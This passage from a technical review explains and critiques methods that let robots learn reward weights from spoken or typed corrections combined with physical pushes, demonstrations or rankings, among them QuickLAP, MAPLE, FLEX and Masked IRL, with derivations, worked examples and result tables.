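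Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the language model is not an accurate model of human speakers, but argue that this matters little because the program only compares how likely the same message is under different rules. This comparison works if the model's errors are similar for every set of rules, but one of their results suggests it has limits. The program learned better from advice written by the language model than from advice written by people, even when the model had seen only the human players' games. People included general strategies, feelings and comparisons such as "orange is like terminator", which the program found harder to use.

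The coffee arm's owner will talk more like those players than like a language model. If she says that the arm "moves like a nervous waiter", a speaker model may give that sentence almost no probability whatever her weights, and the small differences in probability between candidate weights are then unreliable. Abi Nader and colleagues also assume that people choose words to move the robot's weights towards their own, but in QuickLAP the language model interprets the remark directly without having to predict it.

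## Inferring what an utterance means and the weights together

Suppose a semi-autonomous car is heading for a traffic cone and a puddle. The driver says "stay away from that" and turns the wheel, which adds 0.4 to the car's distance from the cone and 0.1 to its distance from the puddle. Most of the methods described so far would first decide what "that" refers to and then change the matching weight. If the parser picks the puddle when she meant the cone, the program raises the wrong weight, and no later step corrects it. But her steering was also evidence of what she meant.

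*Joint inference* uses both kinds of evidence at once. The software keeps several groundings g open and gives a probability to every combination of a grounding and a set of weights:

P(w, g | u, b) ∝ P(u | g) × P(b | w) × P(w, g)

Here u is the utterance and b is the behaviour that came with it, in this case the steering. The last term is the probability of the combination before she said or did anything. To find the probability of a set of weights, the software adds up the groundings:

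P(w | u, b) = Σ P(w, g | u, b)

The sum runs over g. Adding up over w instead gives the probability that she meant a particular object.

### One remark and two objects

For simplicity, suppose the driver cares about only one of the two objects, which has a weight of 2 and is the one she means by "that". At first, each object is equally likely to be the one she means. The parser gives the cone a probability of 0.7. The steering follows the Boltzmann-rational model without its normaliser, the sum over everything else she could have done.

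| | Cone | Puddle |
|---|---|---|
| Parser's probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score for the steering | exp(2 × 0.4) = 2.23 | exp(2 × 0.1) = 1.22 |
| Probability from steering alone | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Parser's probability × steering score | 1.56 | 0.37 |
| Probability from both | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The words and the steering agree here, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone. Joint inference is more useful when they disagree. If the parser had given the puddle a probability of 0.7, the steering would have lowered that to 0.56. A second correction with the same steering and no words would raise the cone to 0.59, making it the more likely meaning of the first remark. A program that committed to the puddle after the first remark would already have discarded the cone.

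The normaliser can matter too. Suppose the driver could also have carried straight on, or swerved the other way and gained 0.1 from the cone and 0.8 from the puddle. Someone worried about the puddle would probably have swerved the other way. Including these options in the normaliser raises the probability of the cone from 0.81 to 0.87.

### Summing over possible commands

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that performs this kind of sum for goals. In one test, a player and a robot move around a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. The player walks a few steps and then asks for something ambiguous, such as "the red key" when there are three.

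For each gem, the software plans how the two could fetch it together. It lists the short commands that would fit the plan, and a language model estimates how likely the player's words would be for each command:

P(u | plan) = Σ P(u | command) × P(command | plan)

The software uses a Boltzmann model to treat the player's steps as evidence. If she is walking towards the yellow gem, the software favours the red key that opens the way to it.

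Over 30 problems, the method gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that used only the words reached 0.55, and one that used only the player's steps reached 0.31. The average for 100 human raters was 0.67. In 25 household problems, such as laying a table, the three versions scored 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. The researchers wrote the problems to include ambiguous requests, so the tests suited a method designed to resolve them.

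The assistant can also act sensibly before it knows the player's goal. When a player asked it to open "the red door" and there were two red doors, it chose the one that led to both gems she might want.

The assistant in this work ignores its own past actions when it infers the player's goal, a precaution that applies to any system that combines evidence. If it treated those actions as part of the player's plan, it could conclude from its own inaction that she wanted something she could get without help.

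Zhi-Xuan and colleagues score every possible goal, plan and command, so their method would be as hard to scale to many feature weights as the speaker models in the previous section.

### The QuickLAP update

QuickLAP avoids the sum by having a language model directly output the relevance mask, shift μ and confidence m described earlier. The formula given there left out the push. The full version below includes it. The mask sets the prior variance σ_p², and the confidence sets the language variance σ_L².

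For a single feature, let c be the change in its weight and ΔΦ the change in the feature that the push caused. The logarithm of the posterior is

log P(c) = c ΔΦ − c² / (2σ_p²) − (μ − c)² / (2σ_L²) + constant

The first term comes from the Boltzmann model of the push and favours a change in the direction the person pushed. The second is the prior, which holds the weight near its current value. The third treats μ as a noisy measurement of the change she wants. The most probable change is where the derivative is zero:

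ΔΦ − c / σ_p² + (μ − c) / σ_L² = 0

Collecting the terms in c gives

c = (ΔΦ + μ/σ_L²) / (1/σ_p² + 1/σ_L²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ_L² gives the update rule that Abi Nader and colleagues published. (One line of their derivation reverses the sign of the weight change, but the final rule is correct.) If the confidence is so low that σ_L² is very large, the language terms vanish and the rule becomes c = σ_p² ΔΦ, the update for pushes alone.

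The confidence becomes a variance through the formula

σ_L² = k² (1 − m)² / (m + ε)²

where k is a constant and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table uses k = 1, σ_p² = 1 and ΔΦ = 0.4, as for the cone. The last column shows what happens if the language model gets the direction wrong.

| Confidence m | σ_L² | Change in weight if μ = 1 | Change in weight if μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
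| 0.24 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.88 | −0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.99 | −0.98 |

At low confidence, the change stays close to the 0.4 that the push alone would cause. At a confidence of 0.9, the push has almost no effect, and a wrong shift is applied nearly in full.

To prevent instability, the software also caps μ at five times the size of ΔΦ, a limit that isn't part of the derivation. In the example, the shift for the cone could be at most 2 and the shift for the puddle at most 0.5. If the push doesn't change a feature at all, the cap for that feature is zero. The driver could therefore add "and slow down too" to a push that left the speed unchanged, and the speed weight would stay the same. Abi Nader and colleagues leave for future work the case where a remark comes without a push.

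### Where QuickLAP departs from joint inference

Like joint inference, QuickLAP balances the words and the push against each other before it changes a weight, but its mask is a *point estimate*, a single answer with no probabilities attached. The derivation starts with a prior averaged over all possible masks, then uses only one mask once the language model replies.

For "stay away from that", the language model could mark only the cone, which would leave the puddle's weight unchanged even if she meant the puddle. If it marked both, with a confidence of 0.5 and shifts of 1 and 0.5, the cone's weight would rise by 0.70 and the puddle's by 0.30. In the joint example, further evidence for the cone would lower the estimate for the puddle, because only one of them explains the remark. But QuickLAP updates each feature separately, so the puddle's weight would keep its 0.30 increase until a later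 correction changed it.

A fuller version might be practical for a short feature list. Six driving features allow 63 masks with at least one feature marked, and the update for each takes one line of arithmetic, but twenty features would allow over a million masks. The language model would also have to supply a probability for every mask, or at least for every feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps this sort of distribution when learning from demonstrations. The robot calculates which set of features a person most likely neglected to show, then asks about that set.

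QuickLAP also doesn't carry its uncertainty about the weights from one correction to the next. The mask sets the prior variance again each time, so the tenth correction can move a weight as far as the first did, even if the previous nine all agreed.

The update can also **count the push twice**, because it includes ΔΦ directly and so do both prompts to the language model. Showing the push to the language model is legitimate in principle. The probability of two pieces of evidence is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*, so the software may use the push to work out what "that" refers to. But if the language model proposes a larger shift for the cone because the push moved the car away from it, the update counts that evidence twice. Suppose the words alone would justify a shift of 0.6 and the language model proposes 1 after seeing the push. With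 σ_L² = 0.25, the weight rises by 0.88 instead of 0.56.

The prompt could also cause the opposite error. It lists the current weights "after a Physical Intervention Update", while the derivation measures μ from the weights before the push. If the driver wants a total change of 1 and the push has already added 0.4 to the weight in the prompt, a language model that accounts for the push might propose only the remaining 0.6. The update would then stop at 0.56, well short of the 1 she wanted.

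### What the simulations found

In the driving simulation, a simulated driver with known weights corrected the car up to four times per run. A planner that used the true weights generated the driver's steering, and the driver's words were one of six phrases, from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone." Abi Nader and colleagues rescaled the learned and true weights, then measured the squared difference between them divided by the number of features. They used the same measure in the arm simulation, in which a robot carried a block past an obstacle.

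| Setting | Pushes only | Pushes with the mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Robot arm | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |

QuickLAP had the lowest error of the three methods on all four roads. Averaged across the roads, its error after one correction was already lower than that of the other two after four. But the paper's headline claim that it reduces error by more than 70 per cent holds only for the two-lane roads. Compared with pushes alone, QuickLAP reduced error by an average of 59 per cent over all four roads, and by 23 per cent on the three-lane road.

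The remaining error may also be larger than it looks. If the rescaling gives each list of weights a length of 1, a list at right angles to the true one would have an error of 2/6, or about 0.33, with six features. QuickLAP's error of 0.35 on the three-lane road would then mean that its weights as a whole had almost no relation to the true ones.

A *language-only* variant kept the push in the prompts but left it out of the update. Its error was 0.202 on the four-lane road, compared with 0.206 for the full QuickLAP method, and 0.043 in the arm task, compared with 0.044. In these tests, adding the push to the update made almost no difference to accuracy.

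The name of this variant is slightly misleading, because much of its information came from the push. Averaged over the four roads, QuickLAP's error was 0.28 when the driver said "Be careful." and 0.17 when she said "Steer clear of the cone.", compared with 0.51 for pushes alone. "Be careful" doesn't name an object, so the language model must have inferred the cone from the scene and the change in features. For the arm, the error varied little between the six phrases, even though one was "AHH!". The use of information from the push would also explain why the version without it, mentioned earlier, did worse.

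### Expert and ordinary users

Abi Nader and colleagues then ran two studies with people. In the pilot, 12 expert users watched the path a simulated arm was supposed to take around a block, then corrected the arm three times with a 3D mouse and their voice. QuickLAP and the language-only variant both learned better weights than the pushes-only method, and the two had similar errors, as in the simulations.

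In the second study, 15 people without special expertise used a steering wheel and pedals to correct a simulated car. Each person tried all three methods, each in a different road setting. Before every round, the researchers showed participants the driving they should teach, and afterwards the participants watched what the car had learned.

| Measure | QuickLAP compared with pushes only | QuickLAP compared with language only |
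|---|---|---|
| Error in the learned driving | Lower (p = 0.040) | Lower (p = 0.015) |
| Overall ranking | Higher (p = 0.022) | Higher (p = 0.048) |
| Understood the person's wishes | Higher (p = 0.023) | – |
| Worked with the person | Higher (p = 0.029) | – |
| Easy to use | No significant difference | – |
| Predictable | No significant difference | – |

The language-only variant did worse here because people didn't talk like the simulated driver. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't match any of the car's features. With such remarks, the full method relied more on the steering. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and QuickLAP avoided the large wrong update that the steering alone would have caused. Another participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model identified the right word because the scene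 contained a cone and no coin.

This study is the best evidence for including both the words and the push in the update, since neither the simulations nor the pilot showed any benefit over language alone. But it is small, and several of its p-values are close to 0.05. The participants also copied a driving style the researchers showed them, so the results don't show how well QuickLAP learns someone's own preferences.

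The delay could be a problem on a real road. Recording the voice took about a second, transcribing it took one to two seconds, and each of the two calls to the language model took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. In the total of 2.8 to 6 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel roughly 40 to 80 metres.

### How far to trust a stated confidence

QuickLAP assumes that the language model's confidence is *calibrated*. When a calibrated forecaster makes statements with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent of them are true. Language models are often too confident, though this varies with the model and the difficulty of the question.

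In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, while their accuracy averaged 79 per cent. They were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones.

To vary the difficulty precisely, the researchers asked models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and how likely the guess was to be right to within a set number of years. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. When the guess had to be right to within a year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent, while the true probability was 9.6 per cent.

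Interpreting a vague remark is a hard question of this sort. If confidence falls less than accuracy when the words are unclear, QuickLAP will rely too much on language when it should rely on the push.

QuickLAP used GPT-4o, which was among the models tested. On the lifespan questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 59.8 per cent and its true average 54.5 per cent. The gap is modest, but its overconfidence grew much faster with difficulty than that of the reasoning models. GPT-4o also gave only rounded figures. In QuickLAP's formula, raising confidence from 0.8 to 0.9 divides the language variance by about five, so rounding can greatly change how much the push counts.

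More recent models can do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their *Brier scores*. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline, and the worst, at 0.367, was the fairly new Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

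Within each generation, the larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. This is a problem for QuickLAP because Abi Nader and colleagues suggest using "mini" or "nano" models to shorten the delay, and those models' confidence estimates might be less reliable.

A badly calibrated confidence estimate can still be useful if it ranks answers correctly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that when a solved problem was paired with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71 per cent of the time. With enough labelled remarks, a designer could convert a ranking like this into realistic variances.

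A model's internal activity may also indicate its chance of being right better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity represents the chance fairly accurately, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one behind the stated confidence. Adjusting the output to match the internal estimate reduced the calibration error. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company's online service may not provide.

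All these tests scored answers as right or wrong, whereas QuickLAP needs an estimate of how far a proposed shift is from the correct value. With k = 1, a confidence of 0.9 implies that the shift is within about 0.2 of the correct value 95 per cent of the time. Researchers could check this by assigning people known weights, collecting their remarks and comparing the actual errors with σ_L² at each level of confidence.

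In the driving simulation, the shifts probably couldn't have passed such a test. The true weight on the cone was 20 or 40, depending on the road, but because features run from 0 to 1, the cap limits any single shift to 5. Unless the car starts close to the right weight, a shift that small can't accurately estimate the whole difference. This matters less than it might, because the car's choices depend on the proportions between weights. But it makes σ_L² more like a setting for how much to trust the language model than a measured error. Abi Nader and colleagues call calibration an open problem and suggest testing the method with deliberately altered confidence values. They also propose adding labelled examples to the prompt or using *conformal prediction*, which sets error margins from a record of past errors.

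### Combining instructions with rankings in MAPLE

Another way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) does this in a learner that combines language with rankings of trajectories. A person might ask for a safe, scenic route, then say which of two routes she prefers and optionally explain why. The reward is a weighted sum of concepts such as speed, safety and scenery.

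The belief about the weights has two factors:

P(w | rankings, language) ∝ P(rankings | w) × P(w | language)

The first is the Boltzmann-rational model for a choice between two options. For the second, the software prompts a language model for weights several times, with some randomness in its replies, and scores any other set of weights by its average distance from the replies:

P(w | language) ∝ exp(−β × average distance from w to the replies)

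The constant β sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The researchers also tried having the language model give a range for each weight and treating all values inside the ranges as equally likely, but this worked less well in both of their tests.

MAPLE keeps a large sample of possible weights and updates it with all the feedback so far, so later rankings can override the language model's first interpretation. QuickLAP can't do this because it stores only one estimate for each weight. However, averaging the distances doesn't keep separate interpretations distinct. Suppose half of the replies to "stay away from that" give the cone a weight of 2 and the puddle 0, and the other half give the reverse. No reply gives both objects a weight of 1, but with straight-line distance, those weights have the same average distance from the replies as either interpretation. The formula therefore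 treats a person who cares moderately about both objects as just as likely as one who cares only about the cone.

Mahmud and colleagues tested MAPLE with simulated users on route planning with ten concepts and on household tasks in a grid world with five. For the routes, they wrote 50 clear instructions and 50 in more natural language, such as a description of a family's weekend drive. The comparison method, B-REX, learned only from rankings.

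MAPLE predicted the users' preferences better than B-REX with both sorts of instruction. Its advantage on the routes was greatest when there were few rankings, and B-REX nearly caught up as more were added. The direction of MAPLE's weights hardly changed with further rankings. The paper suggests that language had set the direction and that the rankings mostly adjusted the overall size of the weights. If so, the rankings would have had little effect on the routes MAPLE chose, because changing the overall size of the weights doesn't change which route is best.

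The choice of language model strongly affected the results in the household tasks. The table shows results after five pieces of feedback. The extra cost is how much worse the learned behaviour was than the best behaviour under the true weights.

| Learner | Preferences predicted correctly | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| B-REX, rankings only | 82% | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with Mistral-7B | 92% | 0.67 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 87% | 0.89 |
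| MAPLE with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 1.00 |
| MAPLE with Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 0.55 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 3.90 |

With GPT-4o-mini, MAPLE predicted preferences slightly better than B-REX but behaved far worse, because the model gave badly wrong weights for certain instructions. The same model had been one of the two best at planning routes. Asking the model several times wouldn't catch such an error if it repeats the error each time, since consistent replies look like certainty. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

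MAPLE also uses language to choose its questions. The most informative pairs of routes are often hard to compare, and the simulated users couldn't answer when the two routes were too similar in the concepts that mattered most. After each question, a user could say how difficult it was. A language model then used those comments to pick, from a list of the most informative questions, one the user could probably answer.

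This helps only if the language model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones better than chance. Mistral-7B did slightly worse than chance in both tests, although it had the best prediction score in the household tasks. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of questions that users could answer rose from 43 to 58 per cent for the routes. In the household tasks, it gained only two or three extra answers over 30 questions, so MAPLE's predictions improved only slightly.

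## Adding, widening and dropping features after a correction

Most of the learners described so far can change only the weights of features their designers listed. Suppose the coffee arm's list contains just speed and height, and its owner says "don't spill coffee on my laptop" as she pushes the arm from the direct path onto the detour. Neither feature involves the laptop, but the software has to attribute the correction to one of them.

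The detour is 0.4 slower than the direct path and no higher, so the update rule for pushes lowers the weight on speed. If that weight starts at 2, the first correction lowers it to 1.6, and the next morning the arm takes the direct path again. After six corrections the weight is −0.4, and the detour finally scores higher than the original direct path. But moving slowly straight past the laptop now scores higher still. With a weight of −1 on height, the direct path at a speed of 0.2 scores −0.38, and the detour scores −0.5. Software that had only her words would probably make the same mistake, since moving slowly does help to prevent spills.

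*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes this problem for physical corrections. In its example, a person pushes a robot to keep it farther from her, but the robot has no feature for distance from people, so it changes its objective in ways she didn't intend. Keeping a probability for every set of weights doesn't solve the problem, because Bayes' rule only gives how likely each set is relative to the others, even when none of them is right.

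One protection is to estimate β, the reliability number from the Boltzmann-rational model, separately for each correction. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives the example of a push to keep a mug upright, which is hard to explain using the robot's only feature, its distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot learned fictitious weights and its motion oscillated. When the software estimated β, it gave the push a low value and changed the weights much less. The robot still didn't learn to keep the mug upright, because that requires a new feature, which a person can name in a sentence.

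### Finding a missing feature by contrast

Several earlier methods used language models to decide what a robot should pay attention to. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) used language to hide irrelevant parts of a scene from a robot that learns by imitation. The robot learns which actions to copy without using a reward function.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, added features to a reward. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and repeats four steps:

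1. It finds the weights that best explain a person's demonstrations, using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward.
2. It plans the best trajectory for those weights.
3. It compares this trajectory with a demonstration, and stops if the two are close enough.
4. If they differ, it shows both to a language model, GPT-4o, which names one feature that could explain the difference and writes the code to measure it.

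For the coffee arm, the planned path would go over the laptop and the demonstrated path would go around it. The language model would probably propose distance to the laptop as a feature, even if the person said nothing. When the researchers tried this on a simulated arm and then moved the laptop, ALGAE earned a *normalized reward* of 0.93, on a scale where the worst trajectory scores 0 and the best scores 1.

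The third step was easier in the test than it would be in a home. ALGAE checked whether two trajectories were close by comparing them on the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have access to. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge closeness instead.

### Three edits in a fixed order

ALGAE can only add missing features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* identifies two other faults in a feature list. A feature may be too narrow, such as the distance to a laptop when the person cares about all electronics, or superfluous, such as the distance to a bowl that nobody cares about. The paper's method, FLEX, uses a typed correction to fix all three faults.

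To add a feature, the software gives a language model the correction, the current features and a description of the scene. The model checks whether those features already cover what the person said. If they don't, the model names one new feature and writes code for it.

To generalize the features, the model first writes out the purpose behind the correction, such as preventing damage to electronic devices. It then checks whether each feature should be widened to serve that purpose and, if so, replaces it with the wider version.

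The model builds the mask by evaluating each feature separately and dropping those the task doesn't need. The prompts include all earlier corrections, which should keep a new correction about the laptop from overriding an earlier one about something else.

The order matters because a new feature may itself be too narrow, and the software should wait until a feature has its final form before checking whether it is relevant. After the edits, inverse reinforcement learning sets the weights from demonstrations, as in ALGAE.

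To widen a feature, the language model picks from properties listed for the objects in the scene. In one test scene, the laptop and the phone were both listed as "metal" and "electronic". Either property would cover both devices, but "metal" would also make the arm avoid forks, so the model has to choose the property that matches the person's reason.

Widening a feature can also change how much its weight affects the arm's behavior. The example code in FLEX's prompts adds up a feature's values for matching objects within a set distance of the arm, then divides by the number of all matching objects, including those out of range. Suppose the arm learned a weight for electronics when a laptop was the only device on the table. If three more devices are later added out of range, the penalty for passing close to the laptop is divided by four. The weight on speed stays the same, so the arm may start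 taking a faster path closer to the laptop.

### Tests in a kitchen grid

The researchers first tested FLEX in a simple grid world, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding dangers such as a stove and a kettle. In the kitchen version, the correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The researchers varied the robot's starting features so that each scenario needed a different combination of feature edits. The table gives the normalized reward for FLEX and three comparison methods, all using GPT-4o.

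| Edits needed | Add only | Mask only | One open prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Widen | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and widen | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and widen | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The add-only method is ALGAE, adapted to use the correction as well as the demonstrations. The mask-only method starts with a long list of features from the language model and removes the irrelevant ones. With the open prompt, the language model is asked for a complete new list in one step.

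A feature that was too narrow hurt the single-edit methods most. When only one edit was needed, FLEX handled every type almost perfectly except widening. A superfluous feature alone did little harm, and ALGAE still scored 0.95 in that case, because learning from demonstrations can set the feature's weight near zero.

These scenarios favour FLEX because the researchers built them by combining its three edits. A method that can't widen a feature is bound to do badly when widening is necessary. The open prompt is a fairer comparison because it could have made any of the changes. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, which is good evidence that separate steps made GPT-4o more dependable, although a newer model might need them less.

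### Five corrections in a row

The next test used a simulated robot arm, and the objects on the table changed between corrections. The paper illustrates this with a coffee task in which the user wants to protect all electronics.

| Stage | On the table | Example correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add the bowl |
| 2 | The bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
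| 3 | The bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| 5 | The phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Widen the laptop to electronics |

At stage 1 the user wrongly thinks the bowl matters, and by stage 3 this mistake pulls the coffee towards the laptop. At stage 4 the arm behaves correctly because any path that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone. The gap in its features only shows at stage 5, when the laptop is gone. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections, averaged over this task and two others. In those, the arm kept a candle away from flammable objects and a bowling ball away from fragile ones.

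Twelve people then typed their own corrections for these tasks. Each used FLEX, ALGAE and the mask-only method, with a different task for each method and five corrections per task. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and leaving the rest of the behaviour alone (p = 0.047). Between FLEX and the mask-only method, only the difference in understanding was significant (p = 0.031). Ratings for ease of use and for working with the person didn't differ significantly.

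The researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the arm's current motion next to the motion they had to teach. Participants only typed corrections, so the study shows that FLEX works with people's own wording, but not whether the same people could also have provided good demonstrations. To check the method on real motion, the researchers later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

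### Training a reward to ignore what doesn't matter

Hwang and colleagues start from the raw state of the scene instead of editing a list of features. Their method, Masked IRL, describes each moment by 19 numbers: the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the positions of a person and a laptop, and the height of the table. A neural network turns those numbers and an instruction into a reward. With few demonstrations, the network can easily learn an accidental pattern. If the person stood beside the laptop every time, it may reward distance from the person rather than from the laptop.

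GPT-4o therefore reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). QuickLAP uses a similar mask to decide which weights a push may change. In Masked IRL, the mask adds a penalty during training:

L_mask = Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s_j) − r(s)|

Here r(s) is the reward for state s, m_j is the mark for the jth number, and s_j is the same state with random noise added to that number. The sum covers all 19 numbers and every state in the demonstrations. If noise in the person's position changes the reward although GPT-4o marked that position as irrelevant, the penalty rises, so the network learns to ignore it. The full training objective is

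L = L_IRL + λ L_mask

where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With a penalty, the network can still use the laptop's position even if GPT-4o wrongly marks it as irrelevant, provided the demonstrations give strong enough evidence that the position matters. Replacing every number marked irrelevant with zero would be simpler, but after such a mistake the network could never learn to avoid the laptop.

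The results support this choice. With perfect masks, zeroing and the penalty both beat a network given the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, zeroing performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still helped. The network without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match Masked IRL, and zeroing needed up to 33 per cent more.

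Hwang and colleagues also trained on vague instructions. Some left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out what to do about it ("Table"). GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrote the instruction to explain the difference between the paths. For example, if the instruction was "stay away" and the demonstrated path bent around the laptop, the rewritten version was "Stay away from the laptop". When several versions fit, GPT-5 returned all of them.

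The correct meaning was among its answers 76.4 per cent of the time, and it gave only 1.12 answers on average. The masks' F1 score rose from 0.670 with the vague wording to 0.783 with the rewritten wording. On preferences that weren't in the training data, Masked IRL with rewritten instructions predicted the better of two trajectories 21.4 per cent more often than the network without a mask did with vague instructions.

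This part of the experiment was fairly easy because each preference concerned only one of three objects, and the prompt named all three. The researchers also used the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting for training, and in practice nobody could identify that round without knowing the right answers.

Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by guiding a real robot arm by hand. Regret, the reward lost by not picking the best trajectory, was 44.8 per cent lower with GPT-4o's masks than for the network without a mask, and 59.4 per cent lower with perfect masks.

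Masked IRL can drop irrelevant inputs but can't add missing ones. If someone puts a phone on the table, none of the 19 input numbers gives its position, so no mask can make the arm avoid it.

### Treating a new object like an old one

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, deal with new objects while leaving both the features and the weights alone. Their software gives a language model some demonstrations and some ordinary shortest paths, and the model states what the person seems to want in general terms, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. In a new scene, the model matches each object to one from training that played the same role, or labels it a distractor. The reward for a new trajectory ξ′ is then

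R_new(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

where R is the reward learned in training and f replaces each new object with its match. The coffee arm would treat a phone as though it were the laptop, so the weight it had already learned would apply. The match is all or nothing, and a cheap calculator would get the same protection as the laptop.

The reason for a preference determines which objects belong together. Amin and colleagues give the example of someone who packs a paintbrush. If she is packing art supplies, modelling clay belongs with the paintbrush, but if she is setting aside painting supplies, it doesn't. A toothbrush belongs in neither group, though its name and shape are similar to a paintbrush's.

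GIFT was tested on four tasks, including packing a backpack and storing valuables in a drawer, with over 50 objects. It was scored on how often its reward picked the trajectory a person would prefer. It did 7 per cent better than the next best method on the two simpler tasks and 20 per cent better on the two harder ones. The alternatives matched objects by their pictures, by their descriptions, or with a language model that wasn't told the person's purpose. Matching by pictures or descriptions, for instance, treated a paper ring as similar to a diamond ring, and a laptop as similar to neither.

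Amin and colleagues also give a limit on the error from replacing objects. If the reward changes only gradually as objects become less alike, the error is at most a constant times the total dissimilarity between the new objects and their matches. In practice, their software makes only yes-or-no matches, so it doesn't measure how dissimilar a poor match is. It also has no option to leave an object unmatched when the match is uncertain, and the purpose the language model infers may be broader or narrower from one attempt to the next.

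### Should language also set the weights?

ALGAE and FLEX both use a language model to choose the features and use demonstrations to set the weights. This makes sense for an owner who can easily say "laptop" but would struggle to say how many seconds of delay a few extra centimetres are worth, because her demonstrations show the trade-off she makes.

Peng and colleagues compared this division of labour with alternatives in three grid worlds and on a simulated arm. They tested seven features with new goals and with the relevant objects moved, and the table shows the results averaged over those features.

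| Method | Source of the features | Source of the weights | Average normalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | Language model, one at a time, after comparing trajectories | Demonstrations | 0.84 |
| Features from one prompt | Language model, all at once | Demonstrations | 0.66 |
| Features and weights from one prompt | Language model, all at once | Language model | 0.67 |
| Raw state | None | Demonstrations | 0.44 |
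| Random trajectory | None | None | 0.46 |

ALGAE's lead is good evidence for choosing features carefully, but it doesn't show much about whether demonstrations are a better source of weights once the features are right. The two methods that got their features from one prompt differed mainly in where their weights came from, and they scored almost the same. The language model tended to list many irrelevant features, and demonstrations couldn't make up for that.

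Earlier results are mixed on whether language should determine the values of the weights. MAPLE made poor choices in household tasks when GPT-4o-mini gave it the wrong starting weights, which is a reason not to rely on a language model for those values. In QuickLAP, language feedback changed the weights directly and helped ordinary drivers teach a simulated car without any demonstrations.

FLEX discards everything a correction implies about the weights. Its derivation assumes that the person's words depend on her preferences only through the features. The paper acknowledges that this fails for "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", which is about both a feature and the size of its weight. If distance to the laptop is already on the feature list, FLEX has nothing to add. The arm will then take the same path again, however often the person repeats the correction, unless FLEX makes some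 other edit or receives a new demonstration.

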